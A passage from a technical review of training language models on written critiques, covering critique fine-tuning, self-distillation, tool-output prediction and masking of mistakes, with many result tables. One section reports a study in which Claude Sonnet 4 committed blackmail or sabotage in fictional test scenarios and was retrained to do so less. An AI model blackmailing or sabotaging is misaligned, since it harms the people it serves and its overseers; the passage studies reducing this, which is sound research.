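$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{20} \log p_\theta(f_t \mid c, x_0, f_{<t}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{48} \log p_\theta(x_{1,t} \mid c, x_0, f, x_{1,<t})$$

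If the critique and the refinement have the same average loss per token, the critique makes up 20/68, or 29%, of the total loss. Its share is probably higher in practice, because people write less predictably than models. GPT-3 had a loss of 1.61 per token on human summaries and 1.37 on refinements. If critiques are as hard to predict as human summaries, their share rises to 33%. A developer can reduce the share by giving the critique's tokens a lower weight. With equal losses per token, a weight of 0.5 reduces it to 17%, and a weight of 0.1 to 4%.

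Some of the loss on the critique will remain no matter how long training continues. If a summary omits three facts and the annotator mentions only one, the model often cannot predict which one.

### The direct test on summaries

Scheurer and colleagues tried this format in an appendix to their 2023 paper. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to read a Reddit post and a draft summary, then write the human critique and the selected refinement. They hoped that writing the critique first would improve the summary, since models often answer better after writing out their reasoning. They gave the model InstructGPT's drafts for the 698 test posts, let it write up to 300 tokens, and trimmed the refinements to 48 tokens.

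Judges preferred this model's summaries to human ones 26.1% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model trained on refinements alone. The 9.9-point gap is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The new model may not have improved the drafts at all. InstructGPT's drafts had a win rate of 22.5% in the first evaluation, but this test was part of a second evaluation, in which the same ILF summaries scored 4.7 points higher. If the drafts' win rate had risen by a similar amount, it would have been about 27%.

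Still, the experiment is a poor test of whether critiques make good training targets, because the two models had different tasks. The ILF model wrote a summary directly from the post, while the other model edited a draft from a lower-scoring model. Models tend to copy drafts in their context, so a poor draft could have lowered the quality of the edited summary.

The second model also had to write its own critique. In training, each refinement followed a critique by a person who had read the post, and the selector had favoured refinements that incorporated it. At test time, GPT-3 had to predict what a person would have said, and a wrong prediction could misdirect the refinement.

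The training settings may also have hurt the results. The researchers reused settings they had tuned for human summaries, including a weight of 0.1 on the prompt, which now contained the draft. With a 300-token post and a 30-token draft, the prompt adds as much to the loss as 33 tokens at full weight. The critique then makes up a fifth of the loss and the refinement just under half.

Scheurer and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of writing both texts, and suggest that a better model, more data or better settings might help. Two more experiments would have narrowed down the cause. The first would train GPT-3 to write a refinement from the post and draft, without a critique. If that model also scored about 26%, the draft would be the problem. The second would give the existing model the human critique at test time, to show how much worse it does when it writes its own.

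### Why critiques might still be useful targets

The summarisation test covered only one possible benefit, that a model might reason better if it writes a critique before its final answer. This benefit depends on the model writing a good critique for every request, and writing it slows each response.

Criticising and answering may also rely on the same skill. A programmer who has learned to spot functions that mishandle negative numbers will probably write fewer of them. If the same is true of models, training on critiques could improve their first attempts, and users would never need to see a critique.

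A critique can also contain a reason that applies to other prompts. The comment that a draft ignored the word "positive" could help with a later prompt that asks for even numbers or non-empty strings, while the line of code that filters out negative numbers would not help there.

The last two benefits don't require the model to write a critique before answering. Developers can therefore put critiques in separate training examples and keep training the model to answer from the prompt alone.

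### One model that answers, criticises and refines

Saunders and colleagues used separate examples in their 2022 work at OpenAI. Their main task was to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and they collected over 6,000 such questions about more than 2,000 texts. They trained a single model on all of the following tasks, mixed together:

| Task | What the model reads | What it learns to write |
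|---|---|---|
| Answer | question | answer |
| Detect a flaw | question, answer | yes or no |
| Criticise | question, answer | critique |
| Judge a critique | question, answer, critique | yes or no |
| Refine with a critique | question, answer, critique | new answer |
| Refine without one | question, answer | new answer |

The loss mask kept only the text or label that a person had supplied for each task. An answer counted in the loss if a person had written it as a demonstration, but not if a model had written it for someone to criticise. The model could therefore learn what was wrong with a flawed answer without learning to produce it.

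Saunders and colleagues trained models on the tasks jointly so that the critic could detect any mistake that the answering model could detect. Their main results measure how well the models criticise and refine, so they don't test whether training on critiques improved the models' first answers. Larger models were generally better at criticising their own answers, even though those answers were harder to fault. Large models, but not small ones, also improved their answers by using their own critiques, and did better than when they refined without a critique, provided that the researchers sampled several critiques and kept a good one.

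One result counts against the idea that criticising and answering draw on a single shared skill. Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that the gap between how well models could tell that an answer was flawed and how well they could describe the flaw narrowed as models grew. They concluded that even large models probably know about flaws that they don't put into words. If models only partly carry over what they know between two such similar tasks, they may not easily carry it over from criticising to answering either.

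### Predicting critiques during reinforcement learning

A stronger test comes from Song and colleagues, who added critique prediction to reinforcement learning. The model makes an attempt, receives a critique and tries again. Besides raising the reward $J$ for both attempts, training teaches the model to predict the critique $f$ of an attempt $x$:

$$\max_\theta \; J(\theta) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta(f \mid c, x)\right]$$

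The model predicts the critique from a separate prompt, which asks it to criticise the attempt. The attempt is only context in this part of the loss. After training, the researchers scored the model's first attempts, which it made without a critique.

The natural comparison is with the same reinforcement learning method without the second loss term. The model trained that way also saw critiques before its second attempts, but its loss did not include the critique tokens. Both methods trained Llama 3.1 8B.

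| Task | Before training | Reinforcement learning | With critique prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 35.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.4% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 95.0% | 97.8% |
| MATH500, trained on the DAPO problems | 37.6% | 52.3% | 56.7% |
| MATH500, trained on the DeepMath problems | 37.6% | 57.8% | 63.6% |

Critique prediction helped in every row, and by more than 50 points on two of the puzzles. It also raised story-writing scores from 6.41 to 8.40 out of 10. On a broader writing test, the gain was only 0.1 points, from 6.29 to 6.39. Unlike the GPT-3 experiment, this one changes little except whether the loss includes the critique, and it shows that critiques can be useful training targets.

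Song and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified mathematical model of early training. When a language model rarely succeeds, most attempts earn no reward and provide little to learn from. At a success rate of 0.1%, it needs about 1,000 attempts to succeed once, but it can learn from a critique after every failure. They also argue that the few successes reveal only some of the features the language model needs to learn, and that critiques can provide the rest.

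Binary Matrix doesn't fit this explanation well. It had the lowest initial success rate, so critique prediction should have helped a lot, but it added only 2.8 points. Reinforcement learning with a single attempt and no critique reached 12.5%, and adding a critique and a second attempt raised that to 95.0%. Reading the critiques was apparently enough to overcome the lack of rewards on that task.

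All the critiques came from Qwen3-235B, a model nearly thirty times the size of the learner, so some of the gain may come from imitating a stronger model's reasoning, as it would if the learner trained on that model's solutions. Song and colleagues showed that written feedback worked better overall than only stating whether the answer was correct, but they compared these only for other training methods, not for critique prediction. Training the learner to predict shuffled critiques, each about a different attempt, would show how much the content matters. It is also unclear whether a few thousand human critiques would have a similar effect, since a model can write a new critique for every attempt during reinforcement learning.

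Training the model to predict critiques also helped it revise its work without outside feedback. When Song and colleagues let it criticise its own answers over several rounds, it improved more than a model that had learned self-criticism only from rewards, though the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

### Predicting what a tool will return

AI agents receive a lot of feedback from software, such as search results, error messages and program output. Developers usually mask this text so it doesn't count towards the training loss. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends training on the model's own reasoning, tool calls and final answers, and masking whatever the environment produced.

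In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) make that output a training target. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on customer-service tasks in which an agent uses a shop's tools. One part of the loss trains the model to predict what the tools will return. The other trains it to act more like a copy of itself that can already see the result. No person or reward model judges the agent's work.

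Guo and colleagues kept the weight on the second part at 1 and varied the weight on prediction. They averaged the loss over the tokens in each part so that long tool outputs wouldn't dominate. The success rate is the share of tasks that the agent completes in at least one of four attempts.

| Weight on predicting tool output | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 27.2% |
| 0 | 29.4% |
| 0.1 | 36.5% |
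| 0.2 | 38.7% |
| 0.5 | 35.7% |
| 1.0 | 34.2% |

Adding a small amount of tool-output prediction raised the success rate by 9.3 points. Reinforcement learning with actual task rewards reached 33.3%, so predicting tool output helped more here than rewarding task success. The decline at higher prediction weights suggests that feedback can take up too much of the loss. If the same holds for critiques, the critique's share of the loss in the GPT-3 experiment, which was not tuned, may have been too large.

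Training on only the prediction part of the loss made the agent worse. Its success rate fell to 20.1%, below the untrained model's. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate several apps, it fell from 16.7% to 5.5%. But these models also barely learned to predict, since their accuracy on the shop's tool output rose only from 32% to 37%, compared with 73% when both parts of the loss were used. The low success rates are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would perform if it had learned to predict its environment.

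These results are consistent with the usual masking rule. Guo and colleagues use a separate prompt for prediction, so the agent never practises writing a tool's output during a task, when it should call the tool and wait for the result.

Tool output also differs from a human critique in that it shows what an action did, but often not what the agent should have done. It is more regular too, since a shop's database normally returns the same result for the same request, whereas two annotators may object to different things in the same summary. The benefit of predicting tool output may therefore not fully carry over to human feedback.

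### Putting the reasons in the answer

The loss can also include reasons without a separate critique if the answer itself states them. Kutasov and colleagues tested this at Anthropic while trying to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from committing blackmail or sabotage in fictional scenarios. They first generated scenarios similar to those in their tests, then trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it had behaved well. Misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

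Kutasov and colleagues then generated new answers with extra instructions in the prompt and removed those instructions before training. In the new answers, the model was more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation openly, whereas in the old ones it might just ignore the chance to misbehave. Training on the best set reduced the rate to about 3%. The results were similar when they limited every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

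The reasons also seem to help in less familiar situations. Training on 3 million tokens of advice, in which the user faces the dilemma, worked about as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios that closely resembled the tests. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader test of its behaviour.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons works better than demonstrating the behaviour alone. That is plausible, but the extra instructions could have improved the answers in other ways, such as by making them more careful or detailed. A more direct test would be to delete the reasons from the better answers and train on what remained.

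Something similar could work for ILF. The refinement could include the annotator's reason, perhaps as a code comment explaining that the task calls only for positive numbers. The loss would then include the reason, and the model would learn to produce it from the prompt alone, without a draft or critique. However, users would get the explanation whether or not they wanted it.

### When the flawed draft counts as well

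Any training example with a critique normally contains something worth criticising. ILF's final step avoids the problem by omitting the draft. If a developer includes the draft and forgets to mask it, the loss gains another term:

$$-\log p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)$$

This term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss with the flawed draft as the answer, and it is the only term that trains the model to respond directly to the prompt, since the critique and refinement come later. A model trained this way learns to write the faulty function first and then correct it. A user who reads only the first answer gets no benefit from the training on the correction.

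However, mistakes in the training data are not always harmful. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained models on computer-generated mathematics problems with errors added to the worked solutions. Before any step, a solution might include a quantity that can't be calculated yet, followed by a marker retracting it. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so those with more errors in their data trained on fewer problems.

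| Chance of an error before each step | Accuracy, errors in the loss | Accuracy, errors masked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.8% | no errors to mask |
| 0.05 | 93.3% | 93.1% |
| 0.1 | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| 0.2 | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| 0.5 | 97.5% | 97.7% |

Accuracy improved with more errors, and masking them made almost no difference. The model still read masked errors, unlike deleted ones, and learned from them how to continue after a mistake, which raised accuracy from 91.8% to 97.7% (right-hand column).

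The errors were random, so the models did not learn to make many mistakes. Suppose that two quantities are correct choices for the next step and eight are wrong. Even if half of all steps begin with an error, each correct choice has a probability of 25% and each wrong one 6.25%, so a model that picks the most likely option will be right. With an error rate of 0.2, the models took back fewer than 0.3 steps per problem on average. At 0.5, they took back between two and four, and masking reduced this number.

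A draft from the model itself contains mistakes the model is already likely to make. Training CodeGen-Mono on its own failed programs would make a common mistake even more likely, whereas Ye and colleagues' errors were spread over many alternatives, with few of each kind.

Their fine-tuning results are also less encouraging than their pretraining results. They took a model pretrained only on correct solutions and fine-tuned it on the data with errors, using LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of extra weights. With or without masking, the fine-tuned model did worse than models that had seen errors during pretraining. Updating the whole model worked but required as much data as the original pretraining.

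Ye and colleagues also found that recognising an error is much easier than correcting it. With a little extra training, a model pretrained on correct solutions could detect its errors with 99% accuracy. Having the model redo any step it flagged as wrong raised its accuracy on one set of hard problems from 78% to only 80%, while pretraining on errors and corrections brought it to 95%. A model can therefore learn to critique its work without becoming much better at the task, at least when the critique only flags errors and doesn't explain them.

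### Masking an agent's mistakes

Software agents can take dozens of steps to fix a bug, and a failed attempt usually contains many good steps. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed attempts by another agent. Claude Sonnet 4 served as the critic and labelled each step in the failed attempts as good, unnecessary or harmful. The harmful steps stayed in the context but did not count towards the loss.

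| Training data | Bugs fixed on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| All attempts, no mistakes masked | 28.5% |
| Successful attempts only | 30.9% |
| All attempts, harmful steps masked | 32.2% |

Masking raised the score by 3.7 points, but this probably overstates its effect, because two models trained on the same data can differ by about a point. Slinko and colleagues also trained several models on the failed attempts alone. In those runs, masking raised the average score from 28.5% to 29.7%, a smaller but more reliable gain.

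A better critic might have achieved more. Claude found only 28% of the harmful steps in 20 attempts that the researchers labelled by hand, so most of the agent's mistakes were probably still in the loss. The critic's verdicts were also used only to mask steps, so the student was never trained on why a step was wrong. Slinko and colleagues describe an earlier method, STeP, that comes closer to training on critiques. In STeP, a stronger model follows each error with a written reflection and a corrected step, and only the error is masked.

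Software can supply the labels too. In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) mask steps that cause a tool to fail or lead to failing tests. This masking and a training schedule that moves from easy to hard problems together added 3.8 points on the same benchmark. But a failing test can be a sensible step, such as when an agent reproduces a bug before fixing it, so a rule based only on error messages may also mask good steps.

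Reinforcement learning can also reinforce mistakes. If a model makes a mistake, notices it and still reaches the right answer, the reward can make every step more likely, including the mistake. To prevent this, *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) masks the steps that the model rejected but still trains on its verdicts about them. Without the mask, the model could learn to rely on checking and write needlessly long solutions.

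### Code marked "do not use"

One might expect a model trained on a critique to learn that the criticized text is bad. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on insecure code, either presented as correct or surrounded by warnings such as "DO NOT USE". Other versions of the training data described the security flaws in prose or only alluded to them. Enkhbayar then asked each model for code that could plausibly contain such a flaw.

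| Training data | Insecure code in the output |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% |
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Insecure code with warnings | 76.7% |
| Prose descriptions of the flaws | 33.3% |
| Indirect references | 23.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

The warnings did little to stop the model from learning the code. It also reproduced the warnings in every output, as one would expect if both the warnings and the code were training targets. Enkhbayar concludes that models learn what text follows other text, but not why someone wrote it.

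The conclusion is broader than the evidence. All six rates are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 outputs per condition. With so few outputs, the 6.6-point difference between the first two kinds of insecure data has a standard error of about 10 points, so the test could have missed a moderate effect of the warnings. The rise from 16.7% to 33.3% for prose descriptions could also be chance. The experiment also covers only one small model.

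The training examples also lacked a secure version of the function to follow the insecure code and the warning, whereas in Ye and colleagues' data a correct step followed every mistake. An experiment closer to ILF would add the secure version after the warning and compare results with the insecure code masked and unmasked.

Masking the draft doesn't remove all of its text from the loss, because a critique may quote a faulty line. This is probably a minor problem, since the model can already see the line in the draft and mostly learns to copy it. If it gives each copied token a probability of 0.95, the loss is about 0.05 per token, so training on those tokens changes the model little. A dataset that includes the critique without the draft is riskier, because the model would then learn to write the faulty line from scratch. The code study's ban on whole lines of code in critiques would largely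 prevent both problems.

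## Training on the critiques alone

Critique fine-tuning (CFT) counts only the critique $f$ in the loss, with the question $x$ and the possibly wrong answer $y$ as context:

$$L = -\log p_\theta(f \mid x, y)$$

At test time the model answers new questions, a task it never practised during fine-tuning. Wang, Yue and Chen nevertheless found that training on critiques worked better than ordinary fine-tuning on answers, and concluded that learning to criticise is more effective than learning to imitate.

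### Fifty thousand critiques by GPT-4o

The training questions came from WebInstruct, a dataset collected from educational and quiz websites, and about two thirds were mathematical. Language models had extracted and tidied the answers without checking them. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote critiques of 50,000 answers and judged about 56% correct. One answer claimed that mitosis, a type of cell division, produces eggs and sperm. GPT-4o explained that meiosis does this, confirmed the rest of the answer and concluded "wrong".

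Wang, Yue and Chen took three base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and fine-tuned them on these critiques. They trained other copies on three sets of 50,000 answers. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training target | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 20.3% | 37.4% | 37.8% |
| Original answers | 16.1% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
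| Answers GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8% | 38.2% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o's own answers | 24.0% | 36.8% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o's critiques | 27.5% | 48.6% | 57.1% |

CFT beat the best alternative by 3.5, 10.4 and 6.7 points. The researchers chose which checkpoint of each model to report by its score on MATH-500, a subset of one of the six benchmarks. This probably made little difference to the comparison, because without that benchmark CFT still leads by 2.1, 9.0 and 6.6 points. The smallest lead is the least certain, because one extra correct answer on the 30-question AIME 2024 raises a six-benchmark average by 0.56 points.

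Some of CFT's lead comes from the alternatives making the model worse. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B scored 85.4% before fine-tuning, 77.4% after training on GPT-4o's answers and 88.8% after training on GPT-4o's critiques. About 8 points of the 11-point gap between the two fine-tuned models therefore come from the drop after training on answers, and about 3 from the gain after training on critiques.

### Shorter critiques, weaker critics and the model's own answers

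Wang, Yue and Chen also varied the training data for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard CFT | 57.1% |
| Shorter critiques | 55.2% |
| Critiques of the model's own answers | 55.1% |
| Critiques mixed with an equal number of good solutions | 54.8% |
| Critiques by GPT-4o mini | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o's answers, no critiques | 50.4% |

Training on the shorter critiques, which were about as long as ordinary answers, still beat training on GPT-4o's answers by 4.8 points, so length explains little of the advantage. Training on GPT-4o mini's critiques beat training on GPT-4o's answers by only 1.6 points, but a fairer comparison would use answers written by GPT-4o mini.

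Training on critiques of the model's own answers worked slightly worse than training on critiques of other models' answers, so critique fine-tuning (CFT) does not seem to need critiques of the model's own mistakes.

The researchers read 50 of GPT-4o's critiques and found inaccuracies in about 20%. In one case, GPT-4o approved a wrong solution to a quadratic equation. The researchers' correction is also wrong. They give the roots as $(-25 \pm 5i\sqrt{213})/86$, but the correct roots are $(-25 \pm i\sqrt{4191})/86$. Critiques of mathematics are evidently hard to check by hand, so the 20% estimate may be too low.

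Training on critiques also did not make the model good at checking itself. With the same sampling settings, it scored 78.8% on MATH when it answered directly and 77.9% when it could criticise its answer and try again up to eight times. When asked how many pairs can be made from four bowls and four glasses, the model once approved its wrong answer of 1 and another time rejected its correct answer of 16. Better self-checking therefore probably does not explain CFT's gains.

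### Solutions inside critiques

A strong model's critique often contains a solution, because the critic may redo the calculation to confirm an answer or show the right method when rejecting one. *Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a GPT-4o critique of a geometry solution. The critique comments on seven steps, then outlines the correct approach and states the final answer. A model that learns to write such critiques is also learning from demonstrations of how to solve the problem.

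Wang, Yue and Chen's baseline, trained on GPT-4o's answers, deals with part of this problem. It used the same teacher and questions but no critiques, and CFT beat it by 3.5 to 11.8 points. If critiques were only demonstrations in another form, the two should have worked about equally well. However, GPT-4o wrote its answers from the question alone, while for the critiques it could also see a worked answer that was right more than half the time. That may have made the mathematics in the critiques more accurate.

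A better control would have GPT-4o correct each wrong answer using its critique, then train the model to write the correction from the question alone. Both methods would then use the same wrong answers and critiques. Wang, Yue and Chen did not run this comparison.

### Critiques against refinements

Zhang and colleagues later ran a similar comparison as a baseline for a reinforcement learning method. They used 4,000 mathematics problems, with GPT-4o as the critic, and averaged accuracy over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

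| Training target | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.04% | 53.23% |
| Expert solutions | 33.04% | 56.25% |
| The model's own correct first answers | 34.27% | 54.84% |
| Critiques | 34.76% | 54.23% |
| Correct refinements | 35.21% | 59.45% |

The closest available test of whether to train on critiques or on refined outputs favours refined outputs. The difference was too small to matter on Qwen2.5-7B, but on Qwen3-8B, training on refined outputs led by 5.2 points, with better results on seven of the eight benchmarks and a tie on the other.

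This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the type of text. Zhang and colleagues kept only correct refinements, and the model being trained wrote them, so they were probably closer to its usual writing than GPT-4o's critiques were. Both methods scored well below reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, which reached 41.18% and 63.75%.

Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, compared CFT with two kinds of teacher-written answers. A larger model wrote all the critiques and answers, using 100,000 WebInstruct questions. These are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

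| Training target | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | S1.1-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Critiques | 41.5% | 38.9% |
| Teacher's answers to the questions | 43.7% | 41.7% |
| Teacher's refinements, with draft and critique as context | 46.9% | 46.1% |

The 39.7% is the average of S1.1-3B's five listed scores; the paper prints 35.4%, which doesn't match them.

In this experiment, imitating the teacher's answers worked better than imitating its critiques, the reverse of Wang, Yue and Chen's result. Which works better depends on the data. When Kapusuzoglu and colleagues trained the Llama model on questions from MetaMathQA instead, imitating critiques scored 2.1 points higher than imitating answers. The starting model may matter too, since these experiments started from models already fine-tuned to answer questions. On the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues confirmed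 that CFT brings a large gain. Wang, Yue and Chen's published model averaged 48.9%, compared with 27.8% before fine-tuning.

The method in the last row differs from both CFT and ILF. The model learns to write the refinement after reading the question, its draft and the critique, but at test time it sees only the question. Its direct answers improved even though it was trained only to revise drafts. To test whether the critiques mattered, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues trained on about 10,000 problems with the same drafts and refinements, changing only the critique.

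| Critique in the context | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About this draft | 55.5% | 31.7% | 12.2% |
| About another problem | 53.3% | 18.3% | 6.7% |
| The same generic text every time | 54.0% | 26.7% | 7.8% |

The training targets were identical, so the differences must come from the text that preceded them. A relevant critique therefore added something beyond the corrected output, but the gain over generic text was only 1.5 points on MATH-500, which has by far the most questions of the three tests. The 5-point gain on AMC 2023 amounts to two questions out of 40.

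### Six hundred critiques of one problem

CFT can work with critiques of solutions to a single problem. *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning on One Problem* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) used a problem about wind pressure on a sail. Ten models wrote 100 solutions, seven commercial models criticised each one, and the researchers kept 600 critiques. For comparison, they also trained on 600 correct solutions to the same problem, written by the same seven models.

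| Training data | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 17.5% |
| 600 solutions to one problem | 22.9% | 15.4% |
| Solutions to about 40,900 problems | 28.9% | 16.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on one problem | 40.2% | 19.0% |
| 600 critiques of one problem | 42.2% | 21.7% |

An outside evaluation put the untrained Qwen model at 32.2%, so its true gain may be nearer 10 points than 15. Even 10 points seems more than a model could learn from one problem about a sail. Wang, Nie and colleagues argue that the critiques bring out reasoning ability the model already has from pretraining. Variety among the solutions seems to help, because the score was lower when one model wrote all 100 of them (37.6% or 38.7%, depending on which model wrote them). Six hundred correct solutions to one problem are presumably much more alike than 600 critiques of different attempts.

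The critics in this experiment were told to give the correct solution whenever an answer was wrong, so the critiques contained demonstrations by design. But these were not always right. In the training example printed in the paper, a solution gives the cube root of 2048 as 12, when it is about 12.7. The critic puts 12 back into the formula, reports a pressure of 32 pounds when the result is actually 27, and approves the answer. One example can't show how common such errors were, but it fits the idea that the model gains more from practising step-by-step analysis than from the mathematical content.

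Results on logic puzzles support the same conclusion. Qwen2.5-Math-7B initially scored 5.0% on questions about ambiguous sentences. Training on critiques of one problem about calculating times raised its score to 28.3%, while training on critiques of an ambiguity problem raised it only to 24.2%. If the critiques mainly taught facts or methods for one kind of task, the ambiguity critiques should have raised the score more.

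If this explanation is right, CFT would also be less useful for current models. Wang, Nie and colleagues report mixed results on models that were already strong reasoners, which have less untapped ability to bring out. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) compares a reasoning model trained on its own critiques with one trained on critiques by the stronger DeepSeek-R1. Both got 7 of the 30 AIME 2024 questions right on the first attempt. After one round of self-correction, the model trained on its own critiques got 10 right, and the one trained on DeepSeek-R1's critiques got 12.

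### Rewarding correct verdicts on code

In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained models to critique programs without using a teacher's critiques. The models wrote their own critiques and received a reward if their final verdict on whether the program was correct agreed with unit tests. The programs came from a model that solved fewer of the training tasks than Qwen3-4B, the smaller model being trained (32% against 44%), so the gains are unlikely to come from copying better solutions.

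Qwen3-4B scored 59.0% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, when 20% of its training data was used for critiques and the rest for writing programs. That was 2.4 points higher than with reinforcement learning on writing programs alone. The exact gain is uncertain because Ruan and colleagues used the same benchmark to choose their checkpoint. The reward also doesn't measure the quality of the explanation, so a poor critique with the right verdict earns the full reward. The result is therefore evidence for training models to judge programs, but not for training them to imitate written critiques.

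Ruan and colleagues found that training on critiques alone made the model worse at producing complete answers, because it learned to evaluate programs instead of writing them. But in Wang, Yue and Chen's mathematics experiment, adding ordinary solutions to the critiques lowered the score. The best mix of critiques and solutions evidently depends on the task and the training method.

### Losses in instruction following

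Wang, Yue and Chen reported that CFT improved general abilities as well as mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 26.6% to 33.5% on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions, such as a required format. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues found the opposite with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose IFEval score fell from 76.9% to 55.6% after training on Wang, Yue and Chen's GPT-4o critiques. When the model was trained on a teacher's answers instead, it scored 77.5%.

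The two results are compatible because the Qwen model had little instruction-following ability to lose. The Llama model had a lot, and it was then fine-tuned to write critiques regardless of what the question asked for. Its programming score barely changed, so the fine-tuning did not damage all of its abilities.

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues blame the critique-writing objective. They also found CFT more sensitive than their own method to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Raising the rate fivefold cut CFT's average score from 39.3% to 30.1% and their method's from 44.8% to 42.2%. Wang, Yue and Chen had used the higher rate successfully, but with half as many examples and batches eight times as large, so their training took about 100 updates, compared with nearly 1,600 in the learning-rate test. Some of the damage may come from training on critiques for too long. A shorter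 run on the Llama model would help separate the effect of training length from that of the objective.

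## Showing the critique to a teacher copy of the model

In self-distillation from feedback, a model that does not see the critique (the student) learns to match the same model when it does see the critique (the teacher). As in ILF, the loss does not include the critique's tokens. Unlike in ILF's summarisation experiment, these newer methods use the same model throughout and collect new drafts and critiques as it learns.

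### Learning from whole second attempts

The self-distillation method of Song and colleagues, which trains the model on second attempts made after a critique, is the closest to ILF. For a prompt $c$, drafts $x_0$ and a second attempt $x_1$, the parameters move in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(R(x_1, c) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x_1 \mid c)\right], \qquad b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(x_0^i, c)$$

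where $R$ is the reward and $b$ is the average reward of $N$ drafts for the same prompt. The gradient term is the one in ILF. With a reward of 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one, setting $b$ to 0 leaves fine-tuning on correct refinements, much as in ILF's code experiment.

Subtracting $b$ lets the model also learn from the failed refinements that ILF discards. Suppose one in four drafts of the function for adding the three lowest positive numbers is correct, so $b$ is 0.25. A correct second attempt then has a weight of 0.75, and a wrong one has a weight of −0.25. As the drafts improve, $b$ rises towards 1 and the weight of a correct attempt falls towards 0, so the model stops learning from prompts it has mastered.

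Reinforcement learning more commonly compares attempts with others of the same kind, so here it would compare each second attempt with the average of the second attempts. That fails when the critiques are good. If every second attempt is correct, each one's score equals the average and it gets a weight of 0, even though three quarters of the drafts are still wrong. With eight second attempts and a 95% success rate, all eight are correct 66% of the time.

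In theory, the update also needs an importance weight, because the model wrote $x_1$ after seeing the critique. The weight is the probability of $x_1$ without the critique divided by its probability with it. If a program has 100 tokens and each is 10% less likely without the critique, the weight is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003. Song and colleagues found that such extreme weights made training unstable, and they got better results without them. The ILF derivation also drops its importance weights, but it does so by assuming that all the refinements are equally probable.

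The table shows how well Llama 3.1 8B did on its first attempts after training. Qwen3-235B wrote the critiques. The reward-only methods use GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same prompt.

| Task | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts with a critique between | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% |
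| Shortest Path | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% |
| Story writing (out of 10) | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 |

Two-attempt GRPO also gives the model critiques, but it mainly teaches the model to use them when they are present. The model's first attempts were about as good as if it had never seen a critique, except on Binary Matrix. Self-distillation did far better on two of the puzzles, but added only 2 to 2.5 points in mathematics. Training the model to predict the critique worked better than self-distillation on the puzzles and MATH500, but worse on writing.

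Song and colleagues also tried adding ILF-style fine-tuning on correct second attempts to reinforcement learning. This combination did worse than the method with $b$ on Knights and Knaves and on mathematics. Self-distillation was among the methods that worked better with full critiques than with only a statement of whether the draft was correct.

### Scoring the draft token by token

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, do without the second attempt. In their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the model writes a draft and receives feedback $f$ on it. The same model then computes the probability of each token in the draft again, this time with the feedback in its prompt. The loss adds up the differences between the two sets of predictions:

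$$L(\theta) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c, x_{0,<t}),\; \bar\pi(\cdot \mid c, f, x_{0,<t})\right)$$

The bar in $\bar\pi$ means that this loss does not update the teacher. Otherwise, training could reduce the loss by making the teacher ignore the feedback. In practice, Hübotter and colleagues use a symmetric variant of the KL divergence, which made training more stable.

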